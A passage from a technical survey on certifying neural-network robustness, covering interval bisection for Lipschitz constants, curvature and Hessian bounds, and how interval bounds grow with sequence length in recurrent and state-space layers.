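For ReLU activations, Clarke's generalised Jacobian replaces the ordinary one. At a point x, it contains all limits of ordinary Jacobians along sequences of points approaching x, and all weighted averages of those limits. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, relate the local Lipschitz constant to the largest norm of any matrix in these sets across the region, including for networks with several outputs.

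In *Validated Computation of Lipschitz Constant of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Guo, Li and Farjudian (2023) enclose the generalised gradient of a recurrent network in intervals, so the same calculation covers both tanh and ReLU. They tighten the result by repeatedly bisecting the input region and searching for the largest gradient.

The method extends a framework for feedforward networks by Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022), in *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*. Their algorithm works on a collection of boxes, starting with the whole region:

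1. Compute an interval for the gradient norm on each box.
2. Take the largest upper end as a certified Lipschitz constant, and the largest lower end as a value that the true constant cannot be below.
3. Discard every box whose upper end is below that largest lower end, since the maximum cannot lie there.
4. Halve the remaining boxes along every coordinate and repeat, until the two values are close enough or there are too many boxes.

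Applied to the two-step example with recurrent weight −0.5, the algorithm gives:

| Bisections | Boxes | Range for the Lipschitz constant | Boxes discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | [1.151, 1.403] | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | [1.267, 1.388] | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | [1.320, 1.378] | 8 |

Each round almost halves the excess over the true value of 1.367. After two rounds, the algorithm has ruled out every box with x₂ above 0.5.

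Zhou and colleagues prove that the algorithm is sound whenever it stops. For differentiable networks they also prove that it is complete, so enough bisections will find the Lipschitz constant to any accuracy. When a box is a single point, the interval gradient equals the true gradient. By continuity, every point therefore has a neighbourhood in which small boxes give an upper bound at most slightly above the true maximum. Finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover the region, so after enough rounds every remaining box is small enough for this bound to hold. An unrolled tanh network meets the continuity condition.

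They claim the same for ReLU networks in general position, which roughly means that the places where different units switch on or off do not coincide more than they have to. Almost every ReLU network satisfies this condition. The claim is too strong for plain interval products, however. The function

ReLU(ReLU(x) + 2) − ReLU(ReLU(x) + 1)

always equals 1, and only the inner ReLU ever switches. At x = 0, forward accumulation gives both terms a derivative of [0, 1], so their difference becomes [−1, 1] however small the box is. Backward accumulation handles this function correctly but fails on the earlier three-layer ReLU network, where splitting the input never lowers the bound below 6.

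### Accuracy and limits of bisection

Zhou and colleagues implemented their feedforward algorithm with arbitrary-precision intervals, rounding every lower end down and every upper end up. They tested it on a random ReLU network with two inputs, in a region of radius 10⁻⁷ around a point where two units switch. The upper end of the resulting interval was 0.3227 from the start. The lower end rose from 0 to 0.0411 after one bisection and matched the upper end to four decimal places after five.

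Three other programs based on sound methods, ZLip, lipMIP and FastLip, returned 0.0411, which is 87% too low. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to floating-point errors. The difference disappeared on larger regions, and on a handwritten-digit network with 784 inputs the programs were less than 0.00001% too low.

CLEVER, which estimates the Lipschitz constant by sampling, can also fail on large regions. Zhou and colleagues used it to track the constant of a network with one input and 3,000 hidden units during training. At one point the estimate jumped to about 127, although the validated value was 2.446.

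The computing time of their algorithm grew almost linearly with the number and width of the layers. The number of inputs matters much more because it determines how many boxes each bisection produces. They put the practical limit at about ten inputs when the algorithm has to bisect.

Two sensor readings over five steps give a recurrent network ten input coordinates, which already reaches that limit, and halving the box along every coordinate produces 1,024 smaller boxes. Hamelbeck and Schiffer accordingly describe the method of Guo and colleagues as tight and especially valuable for short sequences with few dimensions. Letting the initial hidden state vary would add another d coordinates to bisect.

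## Bounding curvature

A Lipschitz constant bounds the change in output using the steepest slope anywhere in the region. A curvature bound K instead limits how far the gradient can move from its exact value at the centre, so a perturbation of size ε changes the output by at most gε + ½Kε², where g is the dual norm of the gradient at the centre.

If the slope actually grows at the rate K, the smallest Lipschitz constant on the ball is g + Kε, which allows a change of gε + Kε². The curvature bound reduces this to gε + Kε²/2, halving the excess over gε. Zhang and colleagues approach the same result by combining Lipschitz constants from many nested balls, but this needs a new constant for every ball.

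The gain depends on how tight K is. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) proves that the curvature bound is at least as tight as one from a Lipschitz constant L if ε is at most 2(L − g)/K. Overestimating K by a factor of ten therefore shrinks this range of ε by the same factor.

### A closed formula for the Hessian

In 2020, Singla and Feizi derived a formula for the Hessian of a feedforward network with smooth activations:

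∇²f = Σₗ Bₗᵀ diag(λₗ ⊙ φ″(zₗ)) Bₗ

The sum runs over the hidden layers. Bₗ is the Jacobian of the pre-activations zₗ with respect to the network's input, and λₗ contains the derivatives of the output with respect to that layer's activations. Each hidden unit therefore adds one term, λ φ″(z) bbᵀ, where b is the gradient of its pre-activation with respect to the input. A unit adds much curvature only if its activation function is curved at z, the output depends on the unit, and the unit depends on the input.

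With a single hidden layer, b and λ are constants, so only φ″ varies. Singla and Feizi take the largest φ″ for units with a positive output weight and the smallest for the others, which gives a matrix that bounds the Hessian from above. Reversing the choice bounds it from below. For deeper networks, they replace Bₗ and λₗ with products of weight norms and steepest slopes, so the bound holds for all inputs but loosens quickly with depth.

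The table compares the resulting certificates with those from CROWN, which encloses each activation function between two straight lines. It gives average certified Euclidean radii for networks that classify handwritten digits and have 1,024 logistic units per hidden layer.

| Layers | Training | CROWN | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ordinary | 0.284 | 0.485 |
| 3 | Ordinary | 0.246 | 0.069 |
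| 4 | Ordinary | 0.195 | 0.005 |
| 2 | With a curvature penalty | 0.325 | 0.847 |
| 3 | With a curvature penalty | 0.398 | 1.078 |
| 4 | With a curvature penalty | 0.406 | 1.053 |

On networks trained in the usual way, the curvature bound helped only when the network had two layers. With four layers, the radius it certified was about a fortieth of CROWN's. The large gains on deeper networks came from training them to have a small curvature bound.

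Restricting φ″ to the values it can take near each image raised the average radius for an ordinarily trained two-layer network from 0.50 to 0.58. For deeper networks, Singla and Feizi tried using the largest local φ′ and φ″ over all units in all layers, but this brought no significant improvement.

### Composing curvature layer by layer

For functions of one number, the chain rule gives (f∘g)″ = f′g″ + f″(g′)². Entesari and colleagues prove a matching inequality for functions of vectors. In Euclidean norms, it is

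K(f∘g) ≤ L(f) K(g) + K(f) L(g)²

where L is a Lipschitz constant of the function and K a Lipschitz constant of its Jacobian. The outer function's slope magnifies the curvature of the inner one. The outer function's own curvature counts L(g) twice because a second derivative involves two changes of input, and both pass through g. Applying the inequality one layer at a time gives a curvature bound for the whole network.

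This method also works for convolutions and for residual layers, which add their input to their output. Tighter Lipschitz constants give a tighter curvature bound. Entesari and colleagues tighten these constants by splitting each activation function into a linear part and a remainder. For tanh, the linear part is z/2, and the remainder's slope lies between −½ and ½. The linear parts of consecutive layers multiply as matrices, so positive and negative weights can still cancel.

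On a six-layer digit network, these curvature bounds gave larger certified radii than the 2020 bounds when used in the same certificate. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained with a curvature penalty had a certified accuracy of 52.1% at a Euclidean radius of 0.14, compared with 42.7% for CRM, a Lipschitz-based method, with the same architecture. The two networks were trained differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the certificate.

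Curvature bounds also narrowed the possible range of robust accuracy for another six-layer network. The certificates proved that 47.16% of the test images kept their correct label within a radius of 0.14. The test for misclassified inputs described earlier used the same curvature bounds to prove that 645 of the 10,000 images had a misclassified neighbour within that distance. Since the network classified 56.19% of the unperturbed images correctly, its robust accuracy is at most 49.74%.

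### Curvature within a region

Sharifi and Fazlyab bound curvature over a stated region instead of over all inputs. They first bound the pre-activations with IBP or a linear relaxation, then find separate ranges of φ′ and φ″ for every unit. For each hidden layer, they multiply two numbers:

- the square of a Lipschitz constant for the map from the input to the layer's pre-activations
- the largest value, over the layer's units, of |φ″| times the size of the output's derivative with respect to the unit.

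The sum over the layers bounds the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian. This bound, together with the network's exact value and gradient at the centre, gives two curved surfaces that enclose the network and touch it there. By contrast, the two planes of a linear relaxation need not match the network's gradient anywhere.

The method was tested on tanh networks that control a simulated point mass and quadrotor. A program splits the input box until it can bound the next state to within 0.01.

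| Controller | Bound | Boxes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass, 2 inputs | Lipschitz | 1,900 | 0.95 s |
| Point mass, 2 inputs | Curvature | 600 | 0.40 s |
| Quadrotor, 6 inputs | Lipschitz | 4.89 million | 679 s |
| Quadrotor, 6 inputs | Curvature | 0.93 million | 386 s |

The Lipschitz baseline computes its constants by semidefinite programming, which takes longer, so comparing the number of boxes is fairer than comparing running times. When the curvature bound also used semidefinite programming for its Lipschitz constants, the quadrotor's count fell further, to 0.46 million boxes.

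For one step of the point mass, the same splitting program needed 8.5 boxes on average with IBP, 4 with the Lipschitz bound, 3.5 with the curvature bound and 1 with CROWN. The curvature bound was still the fastest, at 0.04 seconds compared with 3.3 for CROWN and 15.6 for IBP.

Depth was a greater obstacle. Their method took 0.05 seconds on randomly initialised tanh networks with one hidden layer, 1.9 seconds with two and 47.5 seconds with three. An unrolled recurrent network has at least one hidden layer per time step.

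A controlled system is a recurrence, because the next state depends on the current one. However, these experiments bound the curvature of one step at a time, and enclose the reachable states in a new box before the next step. They do not bound the curvature of the final state as a function of the initial state.

### Interval Hessians

Gründler and colleagues keep a separate interval for every entry of the Hessian, which preserves the signs. Their algorithm extends the backward pass for the Jacobian. It starts from a matrix of zeros, because the output layer is linear, and then takes three steps at each hidden layer:

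1. Multiply the current matrix on both sides by the diagonal matrix of slope intervals.
2. To the diagonal, add each unit's φ″ interval times the interval for the output's derivative with respect to that unit.
3. Multiply by the transposed weight matrix on the left and the weight matrix on the right.

As with the Jacobian, the intervals provably contain the true values and shrink along with the box, so splitting the box finely enough brings the curvature bound as close to the true maximum as desired.

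They certified Sobolev norms, which measure the overall size of a function and its derivatives. The tanh networks had either three hidden layers of 32 units or one hidden layer of 200. After training on a function with a narrow peak, the deeper networks had initial error bounds about ten times as wide as those of the single-layer networks. They also certified how closely a network satisfied a differential equation involving its second derivatives. They did not test classifiers or compare the result with first-order robustness bounds.

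### Using the exact Hessian at the centre

The Hessian at the centre is also computable exactly. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, use it together with a bound M on how fast the Hessian changes. For a change of Euclidean length at most ε, the output rises by at most

gε + ½ max(λ, 0) ε² + Mε³/6

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at the centre. This improves on a curvature bound K if ε is at most 3(K − max(λ, 0))/M. They compute M layer by layer with a composition rule like the one for K.

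On a quadrotor controller of the same size, they compared this with the curvature bound of Sharifi and Fazlyab. At a tolerance of 0.01, the number of boxes fell from 908,000 to 120,000 and the time from 320 to 109 seconds. At a tolerance of 0.001, the number of boxes fell from 1.61 million to 435,000, but the time fell only from 555 to 531 seconds because each box took over three times as long. The program has to compute a Hessian and its largest eigenvalue for every box.

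### The second derivative of an activation function

All of these methods need bounds on φ″. For tanh,

tanh″(z) = −2 tanh(z)(1 − tanh²(z)).

The second derivative of tanh is positive for negative z and negative for positive z. It peaks at 0.770 when z = −0.658, falls to −0.770 at z = 0.658 and approaches zero as z goes to ±∞. Its maximum and minimum on an interval occur at the endpoints or at any turning point inside it, so evaluating it at those points gives its range. The second derivative of the logistic function follows the same pattern, but its magnitude peaks at only 0.096, at z = ±1.317.

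| Pre-activation | Second derivative of tanh | Second derivative of the logistic function |
|---|---|---|
| [0.4, 0.6] | [−0.764, −0.650] | [−0.067, −0.047] |
| [−0.5, 1] | [−0.770, 0.727] | [−0.091, 0.058] |
| [−3, −2] | [0.020, 0.136] | [0.041, 0.080] |

If the interval contains zero, the sign of φ″ is unknown and the unit may curve either way.

### The recurrent recursion

The experiments above all use feedforward networks, but the recursion extends directly to recurrent ones. The formulas and numbers that follow come from applying the chain rule to the unrolled cell, not from a published experiment. Gründler and colleagues also mention a general framework by Laurel and colleagues that bounds first and second derivatives through automatic differentiation. In principle, this framework could be applied to an unrolled network.

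Take unit i of the simple cell at step t, with pre-activation z = z_{t,i}. Let g be the gradient of z with respect to all the inputs so far. The gradient of h_{t,i} = φ(z) is φ′(z)g, and differentiating again with the product rule gives

∇²h_{t,i} = φ″(z) ggᵀ + φ′(z) Σₖ Wᵢₖ ∇²h_{t−1,k}.

The first term is the curvature this unit adds, and the sum carries forward the curvature of the previous hidden state. The current input xₜ enters z linearly, so it affects the Hessian only through g. The recursion starts from zero even when h₀ can vary, because h₀ is then another input.

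With intervals, each step runs as follows:

1. Compute the box for the hidden state, and from the pre-activation intervals find the ranges of φ′ and φ″.
2. Compute an interval for each entry of g by forward accumulation.
3. Form ggᵀ. Treat the diagonal entries as squares, so that an entry of g in [−1, 2] gives [0, 4] instead of [−2, 4].
4. Multiply by the interval for φ″ and add φ′ times the weighted sum of the previous Hessians.

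After the last step, the output weights combine the units' Hessians into one for the margin.

### The two-step example

The cell hₜ = tanh(0.5 hₜ₋₁ + xₜ) starts from zero, and both inputs lie in [0.4, 0.6]. The gradient of the second pre-activation is 0.5 tanh′(x₁) with respect to x₁, which lies in [0.356, 0.428], and exactly 1 with respect to x₂. At step 2, φ″ lies in [−0.770, −0.713]. The recursion gives:

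| Second derivative of h₂ | Calculation | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| With respect to x₁ twice | [−0.770, −0.713] × [0.356, 0.428]² + [0.509, 0.719] × 0.5 × [−0.764, −0.650] | [−0.416, −0.256] |
| With respect to x₁ and x₂ | [−0.770, −0.713] × [0.356, 0.428] | [−0.329, −0.254] |
| With respect to x₂ twice | [−0.770, −0.713] × 1² | [−0.770, −0.713] |

The mixed derivative appears twice in the Hessian, so the sum of the largest absolute values is K = 0.416 + 2 × 0.329 + 0.770 = 1.844. This is a valid curvature bound when ε limits the largest coordinate. At the centre, the derivatives of h₂ are 0.240 and 0.611, so g = 0.851. For a perturbation of 0.1:

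| Method | Bound on the change in h₂ |
|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant, 1.027 × 0.1 | 0.1027 |
| Curvature, 0.851 × 0.1 + ½ × 1.844 × 0.1² | 0.0943 |
| True largest change | 0.0938 |

Even a crude K helps here. Replacing every slope with 1 and every φ″ with 0.770 raises K to 2.117, but the bound on the change is still only 0.0957, because any error in K is multiplied by ε² rather than by ε, as an error in a Lipschitz constant would be.

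The second-order formula also certifies a larger radius within which h₂ stays above 0.5. The Lipschitz calculation could certify at most about 0.117. On a box of radius 0.127, K is 1.876, and the second-order formula certifies the whole box. The true limit is 0.128.

The signs of the Hessian entries further tighten the bound on increases. Since h₂ rises with both inputs, its largest increase occurs at the upper corner, (0.6, 0.6). All the second derivatives are negative, so its slope decreases on the way there. The Hessian entries sum to at most −1.477, which limits the increase to 0.0851 − 0.0074 = 0.0777. The true increase is 0.0769, while the Lipschitz constant gives a bound of 0.1027 in either direction.

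Bounding only the largest absolute eigenvalue loses some of this precision. For the same entries, that bound is 0.967. If each of n coordinates moves by ε, the squared Euclidean length of the change is nε², so the eigenvalue bound must be multiplied by n. With two inputs, this gives a K of 1.933, compared with 1.844 from summing the individual entries. For a sequence with 300 input coordinates, the factor is 300, and summing the entries can give a much smaller K if most of them are near zero.

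### Cross terms from gates

Gated cells multiply quantities that both depend on the input. For two such quantities a and b, the product rule gives

∇²(ab) = a∇²b + b∇²a + ∇a∇bᵀ + ∇b∇aᵀ.

The last two terms are cross terms, which remain even if a and b are both linear. The function xy, for example, has a mixed second derivative of 1 although both factors are linear. Cross terms can also curve the output upwards in one direction and downwards in another, as xy does.

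For an LSTM's cell state, sₜ = f sₜ₋₁ + i c with candidate c, the Hessian is

∇²sₜ = f∇²sₜ₋₁ + sₜ₋₁∇²f + ∇f∇sₜ₋₁ᵀ + ∇sₜ₋₁∇fᵀ

plus the same four kinds of term for i and c. Each gate's own Hessian follows the recursion for the simple cell. The hidden state o tanh(sₜ) adds another pair of cross terms, and the program has to carry Hessians for both the hidden state and the cell state.

Cross terms can outweigh the curvature of the gates. In the earlier LSTM unit, the forget gate lay in [0.6, 0.8] and the old cell state in [−0.5, 1]. Suppose an earlier input changes the forget gate's pre-activation at a rate of 0.5 and the old cell state at a rate of 0.4. The logistic function's second derivative then contributes at most 0.096 × 0.5² × 1 = 0.024 in magnitude to the second derivative of the cell state, while the cross terms contribute at most 2 × (0.24 × 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.096.

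A GRU's update is easier to bound in the form n + z(hₜ₋₁ − n). The cross terms in its Hessian multiply ∇z by the gradient of hₜ₋₁ − n, so computing that gradient first keeps any cancellation between ∇hₜ₋₁ and ∇n.

For a diagonal state-space layer with fixed coefficients, the state is linear in the layer's input and its Hessian is zero. In Mamba, the decay aₜ does not depend on the state, so the recursion separates into simple cases for each state coordinate:

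- For two earlier inputs, the second derivative is aₜ times its value at the previous step.
- For one earlier input and the current one, it is the derivative of aₜ times the derivative of hₜ₋₁.
- For the current input twice, it is hₜ₋₁ times the second derivative of aₜ, plus the second derivative of the added term.

The layers around the recurrence, including SiLU and normalisation, add curvature of their own.

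### Memory and computation

If each of the T steps takes an input of k numbers, the Hessian has (Tk)² entries, so doubling T quadruples its size. The forward recursion stores one such matrix for each of the d hidden units.

For a single output, the closed formula needs only one. Applied to the unrolled cell, it becomes

∇²f = Σₜ Σᵢ λ_{t,i} φ″(z_{t,i}) g_{t,i} g_{t,i}ᵀ

where λ_{t,i} is the derivative of the output with respect to h_{t,i}, including its effect through all later steps. A backward pass bounds every λ first. A forward pass then computes the gradients g and adds each unit's term to a single matrix.

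If only K matters, the program can avoid matrices of second derivatives altogether. Let G_{t,i} bound the sum of the absolute entries of g_{t,i}. Since the absolute entries of ggᵀ add up to the square of that sum,

K = Σₜ Σᵢ |λ_{t,i}| |φ″(z_{t,i})| G_{t,i}²

is a valid bound when ε limits the largest coordinate, using the largest possible value of each factor. The recursion for G needs only one number per unit. It multiplies the previous step's values by their largest slopes and the absolute recurrent weights, then adds the absolute input weights.

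For d = 64, k = 3 and T = 100, the approximate requirements are:

| Method | Second-derivative intervals stored | Multiplications, ignoring the constant factor for intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Forward recursion | 5.8 million | 12 billion |
| One matrix, summed over units | 90,000 | 250 million |
| K only | none | 0.8 million |

At 1,000 steps, the forward recursion would store 576 million intervals, or about 9 gigabytes in double precision. The single matrix would take 144 megabytes. Using symmetry halves both figures.

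The method that needs the least computation ignores all cancellation, both within the gradients and between the terms of different units. The two-step example has no cancellation, so this method also returns 1.844. When signs are mixed, the full matrix can give a much tighter bound.

### Why ReLU networks need something else

Two inputs on either side of a ReLU's corner can be arbitrarily close while the slopes there differ by 1, so no finite constant K bounds how fast the gradient changes.

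The problem remains if the centre lies away from the corner. A ReLU has value 0 and slope 0 at z = −a, and value a at z = a. A quadratic bound centred at z = −a must therefore satisfy a ≤ ½K(2a)², so K must be at least 1/(2a), which is 50 when the centre is 0.01 from the corner. In a box that crosses no corner, the network is linear and K = 0 is valid, but the Lipschitz bound is then already exact.

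Smoothing ReLU's corner at z = 0 still leaves a trade-off between approximating ReLU closely and keeping the curvature small. The function log(1 + e^(βz))/β approaches ReLU as β grows, but its maximum second derivative, β/4, grows too.

Some activation functions whose second derivative jumps still allow a curvature bound. The exponential linear unit, in its usual form, equals z for positive inputs and eᶻ − 1 for negative ones. Its slope is continuous, and its second derivative stays between 0 and 1 except at zero, where it is undefined. Entesari and colleagues' composition rule still applies because it uses the Lipschitz constant of the Jacobian instead of the Hessian.

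Two-layer ReLU networks have no finite curvature bound, but Singla and Feizi construct a quadratic function that provably stays below the margin. Their method gave better certificates than a version of CROWN.

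## How the bounds behave as the sequence gets longer

The effect of a perturbation on a recurrent network can die out within a few steps while the bounds on that effect keep growing. The bounds grow because the method encloses the possible hidden states in a new box at every step, so the growth depends on how the cell transforms its state. For some cells the bounds level off, and one calculation then covers sequences of any length.

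### The wrapping effect

Xie and Alanwar adapt an example from Moore, a linear cell with two hidden units:

hₜ = W hₜ₋₁ + (0.5, 0.5) xₜ

The rows of W are (0.6, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.6), each xₜ lies between −ε and ε, and h₀ is zero. W rotates the state by 45° and multiplies its length by 0.849. The effect of each input therefore fades by about 15% per step, and the length of the state never exceeds about 4.7ε.

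The boxes still grow. A square rotated by 45° becomes a diamond, and the smallest upright square around that diamond is √2 times as wide as the original. Since √2 × 0.849 ≈ 1.2, the box widens by 20% at every step before the new input adds to it. After t steps, its radius in each coordinate is 2.5ε(1.2ᵗ − 1).

| Steps | IBP radius, both units | Smallest possible radius, unit 1 | Smallest possible radius, unit 2 |
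|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5ε | 0.5ε | 0.5ε |
| 2 | 1.1ε | 1.1ε | 0.5ε |
| 3 | 1.82ε | 1.46ε | 0.86ε |
| 10 | 13.0ε | 2.51ε | 2.10ε |
| 50 | 22,700ε | 3.03ε | 2.68ε |

The loss first appears in unit 2 at the second step. The second row of W subtracts one unit from the other, and both equal 0.5x₁ after step 1, so their difference is zero. IBP still adds 0.6ε for it because of the dependency problem.

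The long-run growth factor of a linear cell is the spectral radius of its matrix, which is the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue. Each step multiplies the true state by W, which has spectral radius 0.849, and the box widths by |W|, which has spectral radius 1.2, so the box eventually grows even though the state shrinks. The gap tends to be larger in wider networks. If the d² entries of W are independent and normally distributed, the spectral radius of |W| is larger than that of W by a factor of roughly √(2d/π), which is 6.4 for 64 units. A random matrix of that size with spectral radius 0.9 eventually shrinks every state, but the boxes grow almost sixfold per step.

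Bounding the derivatives solves the problem for this cell. The cell is linear, so a program can multiply the signed matrices before taking absolute values, as with S4. Summing the absolute derivatives of each unit with respect to all the inputs gives exactly the smallest possible radii listed in the table.

### A contracting LSTM with a wide box

In a nonlinear cell, tanh eventually stops the boxes from growing, but their final width may depend little on ε. Xie and Alanwar construct an LSTM with two hidden units whose biases hold the input and output gates at 0.9997 and the forget gate at 0.0003. The candidate has the matrix W above as its recurrent weights, and both of its input weights are 0.5.

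The network contracts. Differences between two trajectories under the same inputs shrink by about 15% per step, and if every input lies between −ε and ε, any two reachable hidden states lie within 9.4ε of each other. Yet for every positive ε the IBP box for the hidden state converges to a width of at least 0.94. This is because the radius ν of the box roughly follows

ν ← tanh(tanh(1.2ν + 0.5ε)).

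Near zero, this map multiplies the radius ν by 1.2, so any positive radius grows until the two tanh functions stop its growth at about 0.47. With ε = 10⁻⁴, the limiting box is 0.9435 wide. Across 2,000 random input sequences, the hidden state at step 400 varied by only 0.00036.

A smaller perturbation only delays the growth. The box reaches half its limiting radius after 39 steps for ε = 10⁻⁴, after 90 steps for 10⁻⁸ and after 140 steps for 10⁻¹². Each hundredfold reduction in ε therefore delays it by about 25 steps.

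Unlike the state bounds, which end up too wide by a fixed amount, the derivative bounds grow without limit. Once the box is at its full width, IBP can only place the two tanh slopes in each step of the chain rule in [0.74, 1] and [0.78, 1], although both are almost exactly 1. Each multiplication by W then widens the derivative intervals by about 20% or more, while the true derivatives shrink by 15%.

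### Sums over paths

For very small perturbations, IBP multiplies the radius of each input to an elementary operation by the absolute value of the local derivative and adds the results. The network's output radius is therefore ε times a sum over all paths from the perturbed inputs to the output, where each path contributes the product of its absolute local derivatives. The true derivative adds the same products with their signs, so positive and negative paths can cancel.

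For a recurrent cell, the sums over all paths through one step form a matrix Mₜ. Xie and Alanwar prove that no entry of Mₜ is smaller than the corresponding entry of |Jₜ|, where Jₜ is the true Jacobian of the new state with respect to the old one. IBP loses precision in two places:

- Between steps, it multiplies absolute values, and |J₂||J₁| can be larger than |J₂J₁|. This is the wrapping effect.
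- Within a step, Mₜ can already be larger than |Jₜ| because several paths lead from one state coordinate to another.

The simple cell has only one path between any two units in a step, so Mₜ equals |Jₜ| and all the loss of tightness comes from wrapping. In an LSTM, the old hidden state reaches the new cell state through the forget gate, the input gate and the candidate. If the paths through the two gates contribute 0.5 and −0.5 to the derivative, they cancel, but IBP adds their absolute values and gets 1. This overcounting can be enough to make the boxes grow. For one two-unit GRU, Xie and Alanwar found a spectral radius of 0.61 for |J| and 1.61 for M.

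At a fixed sequence length, interval bounds on the Jacobian approach the true Jacobian as ε shrinks, because the slope intervals converge to the true slopes. IBP's state bounds also shrink, but the ratio of their width to the true range does not improve.

The ε needed for tight derivative bounds depends on the sequence length, because the slope intervals are computed from the state boxes. In the contracting LSTM with ε = 10⁻⁸, the hidden box has a radius of 9 × 10⁻⁷ after 20 steps, so the slopes are known almost exactly and the derivative bounds are tight. By step 120, the box is close to its full width.

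### Comparing growth rates

These results suggest a test to run before attempting a certificate. It compares how fast differences really grow along a typical sequence with how fast IBP makes them grow:

1. Run the network on an unperturbed sequence and store the states.
2. Carry a random vector through the Jacobians Jₜ. After each step, record the natural logarithm of its growth factor and rescale it to length 1.
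3. Do the same with a vector of positive entries and the matrices Mₜ. There is no need to construct Mₜ. Run the interval cell on a box centred on the stored state, with radii equal to the vector times 10⁻⁸ and no input perturbation, then divide the resulting radii by 10⁻⁸.
4. Average each list of logarithms. This gives the two growth rates, λ_J and λ_M, in nats per token.

A positive λ_J means the network itself amplifies small changes, so no sound method can give small bounds for long sequences. If λ_J is negative and λ_M is positive, the network shrinks small changes but the IBP boxes still grow, so a tighter method may succeed where IBP fails. If both are negative, IBP should remain usable for small perturbations. These conclusions are not proofs, because the rates describe tiny perturbations around one sequence.

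Xie and Alanwar measured both rates for LSTMs and GRUs trained to classify film reviews. For the median review, λ_J was negative in every network, but λ_M was between 0.16 and 0.84, so the boxes grow by a factor of 1.17 to 2.3 per token. They become a million times wider in 86 tokens at the lower rate and in 17 at the higher rate.

A negative λ_J is common in practice. Miller and Hardt (2019), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, found that trained networks are often stable on real data even when their weights do not guarantee stability for every input.

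### Three kinds of recurrence

Xie and Alanwar divide recurrent layers into three regimes by how a step changes a box. They tested all three with small two-layer networks on film reviews of up to 512 words. In one experiment, they placed neutral text before the review and perturbed every word slightly. In another, they perturbed a single word and measured how the certified radius changed with the word's distance from the end. Looseness in the table is the margin lost under IBP divided by the margin loss predicted from the true gradient.

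| Recurrence | Layers tested | Measured effect of length |
|---|---|---|
| Nonnegative diagonal | Mamba, S4D-type, minGRU-type | From 256 to 4,096 words of neutral text, median looseness changed by a factor of 0.69 to 1.06 |
| Complex diagonal | Complex S4D | Looseness was 4.8 × 10⁶⁵ with no added text, and the bounds overflowed on almost every review from 1,024 added words |
| Gated | LSTM, GRU | The certified radius for one word fell to 0.012% or less within 16 steps, and to zero from 128 steps |

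**Nonnegative diagonal layers** multiply each state coordinate by a separate decay factor that is never negative. The recurrence doesn't rotate the state, and no paths cancel between steps, so once the decay factors and added terms have bounds, the recurrence adds no looseness. For Mamba, the certified radius for one word grew by a median factor of 10 to 18 as the word's distance increased from 1 to 1,024, because distant words have less effect.

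The bounds were still loose at every length, with looseness in the hundreds or more, because computing the decays and added terms already loses a great deal of tightness. The proof of exactness covers each layer's recurrence separately, so looseness could in principle grow with distance in a stack of two layers. No theorem explains why it stayed flat in these networks.

**Complex diagonal layers** treat pairs of state coordinates as complex numbers. Each step multiplies such a number by a fixed λ, which shrinks it by |λ| and rotates it by an angle θ. An upright box around it grows by a factor of

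|λ|(|cos θ| + |sin θ|).

If |λ| is below 0.707, the boxes shrink at any angle. Layers with long memories need |λ| close to 1, where even a slight rotation makes the boxes grow. For |λ| = 0.99, they grow whenever θ is more than about 0.6° from a multiple of 90°. With disks, which a rotation leaves unchanged, the bounds for the same networks had a looseness between 5,200 and 6,200 at every length.

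**Gated cells** combine both kinds of loss. In the trained networks, the boxes reached their full width after a few dozen words, but zonotopes and CROWN's linear bounds stayed useful over longer distances. Contrary to Xie and Alanwar's prediction, the looseness for gated cells did not grow tenfold with the amount of neutral text. The boxes may already have been at full width after the review alone, leaving little room for growth.

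### The steady-state box

For a nonnegative diagonal layer, the box for each state coordinate settles at a size that follows directly from the recursion. Recall that one step changes the centre c and radius r to

c′ = aᶜc + uᶜ

r′ = aʰⁱr + aʳ|c| + uʳ

where the decay a and the added term u have centres aᶜ and uᶜ and radii aʳ and uʳ, and aʰⁱ is the largest decay. Suppose these bounds are the same at every step. The centre stops moving when c′ = c, and the radius stops growing when r′ = r. Solving the two equations gives

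c* = uᶜ/(1 − aᶜ)

r* = (aʳ|c*| + uʳ)/(1 − aʰⁱ).

Since aʰⁱ is below 1, the box converges to these values from any start, and a state inside the steady-state box never leaves it.

Take a decay in [0.88, 0.92] and an added term in [0.09, 0.11]. Then aᶜ = 0.9, aʳ = 0.02, uᶜ = 0.1 and uʳ = 0.01, so

c* = 0.1/0.1 = 1

r* = (0.02 × 1 + 0.01)/0.08 = 0.375.

The steady-state box is [0.625, 1.375]. Its upper end is exact, because a decay of 0.92 and an added term of 0.11 give a steady state of 0.11/(1 − 0.92) = 1.375. The lower end is somewhat loose, because the lowest state that can persist is 0.09/(1 − 0.88) = 0.75. Two-thirds of the radius comes from uncertainty in the decay, and that uncertainty would matter more if the state settled further from zero.

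The same calculation works for a repeating passage of text. The program composes the steps of one repetition into a single map, using the product of the largest decays in place of aʰⁱ, and solves for that map's fixed point. This gives one box for each position in the passage, and these boxes are the inputs to the next layer. The work depends on the length of the passage but not on how often it repeats.

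### Certificates for every number of repetitions

A certificate based on the steady-state box covers only the limit of infinitely many repetitions. Xie and Alanwar show this with a layer whose decay is exactly 0.5 and whose added term lies in [0.9, 1.1], which gives a steady-state box of [1.8, 2.2]. If the prediction is correct whenever the state exceeds 1.45, the limit is certified. But after one context word and a one-word document, the state can be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.35, where the prediction is wrong.

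Approaching the limit can also take many steps. In one network trained on individual bytes, a state coordinate took on the order of 60 million bytes.

A larger box covers every number of repetitions at once. Starting from zero, the centre moves steadily towards c* and never passes it. The radius never exceeds the larger of r* and the limit it would reach if the centre were reset to zero before each repetition. The box therefore covers the interval between 0 and c*, extended on both sides by this bound on the radius. In the example with c* = 1 and r* = 0.375, the box is [−0.375, 1.375].

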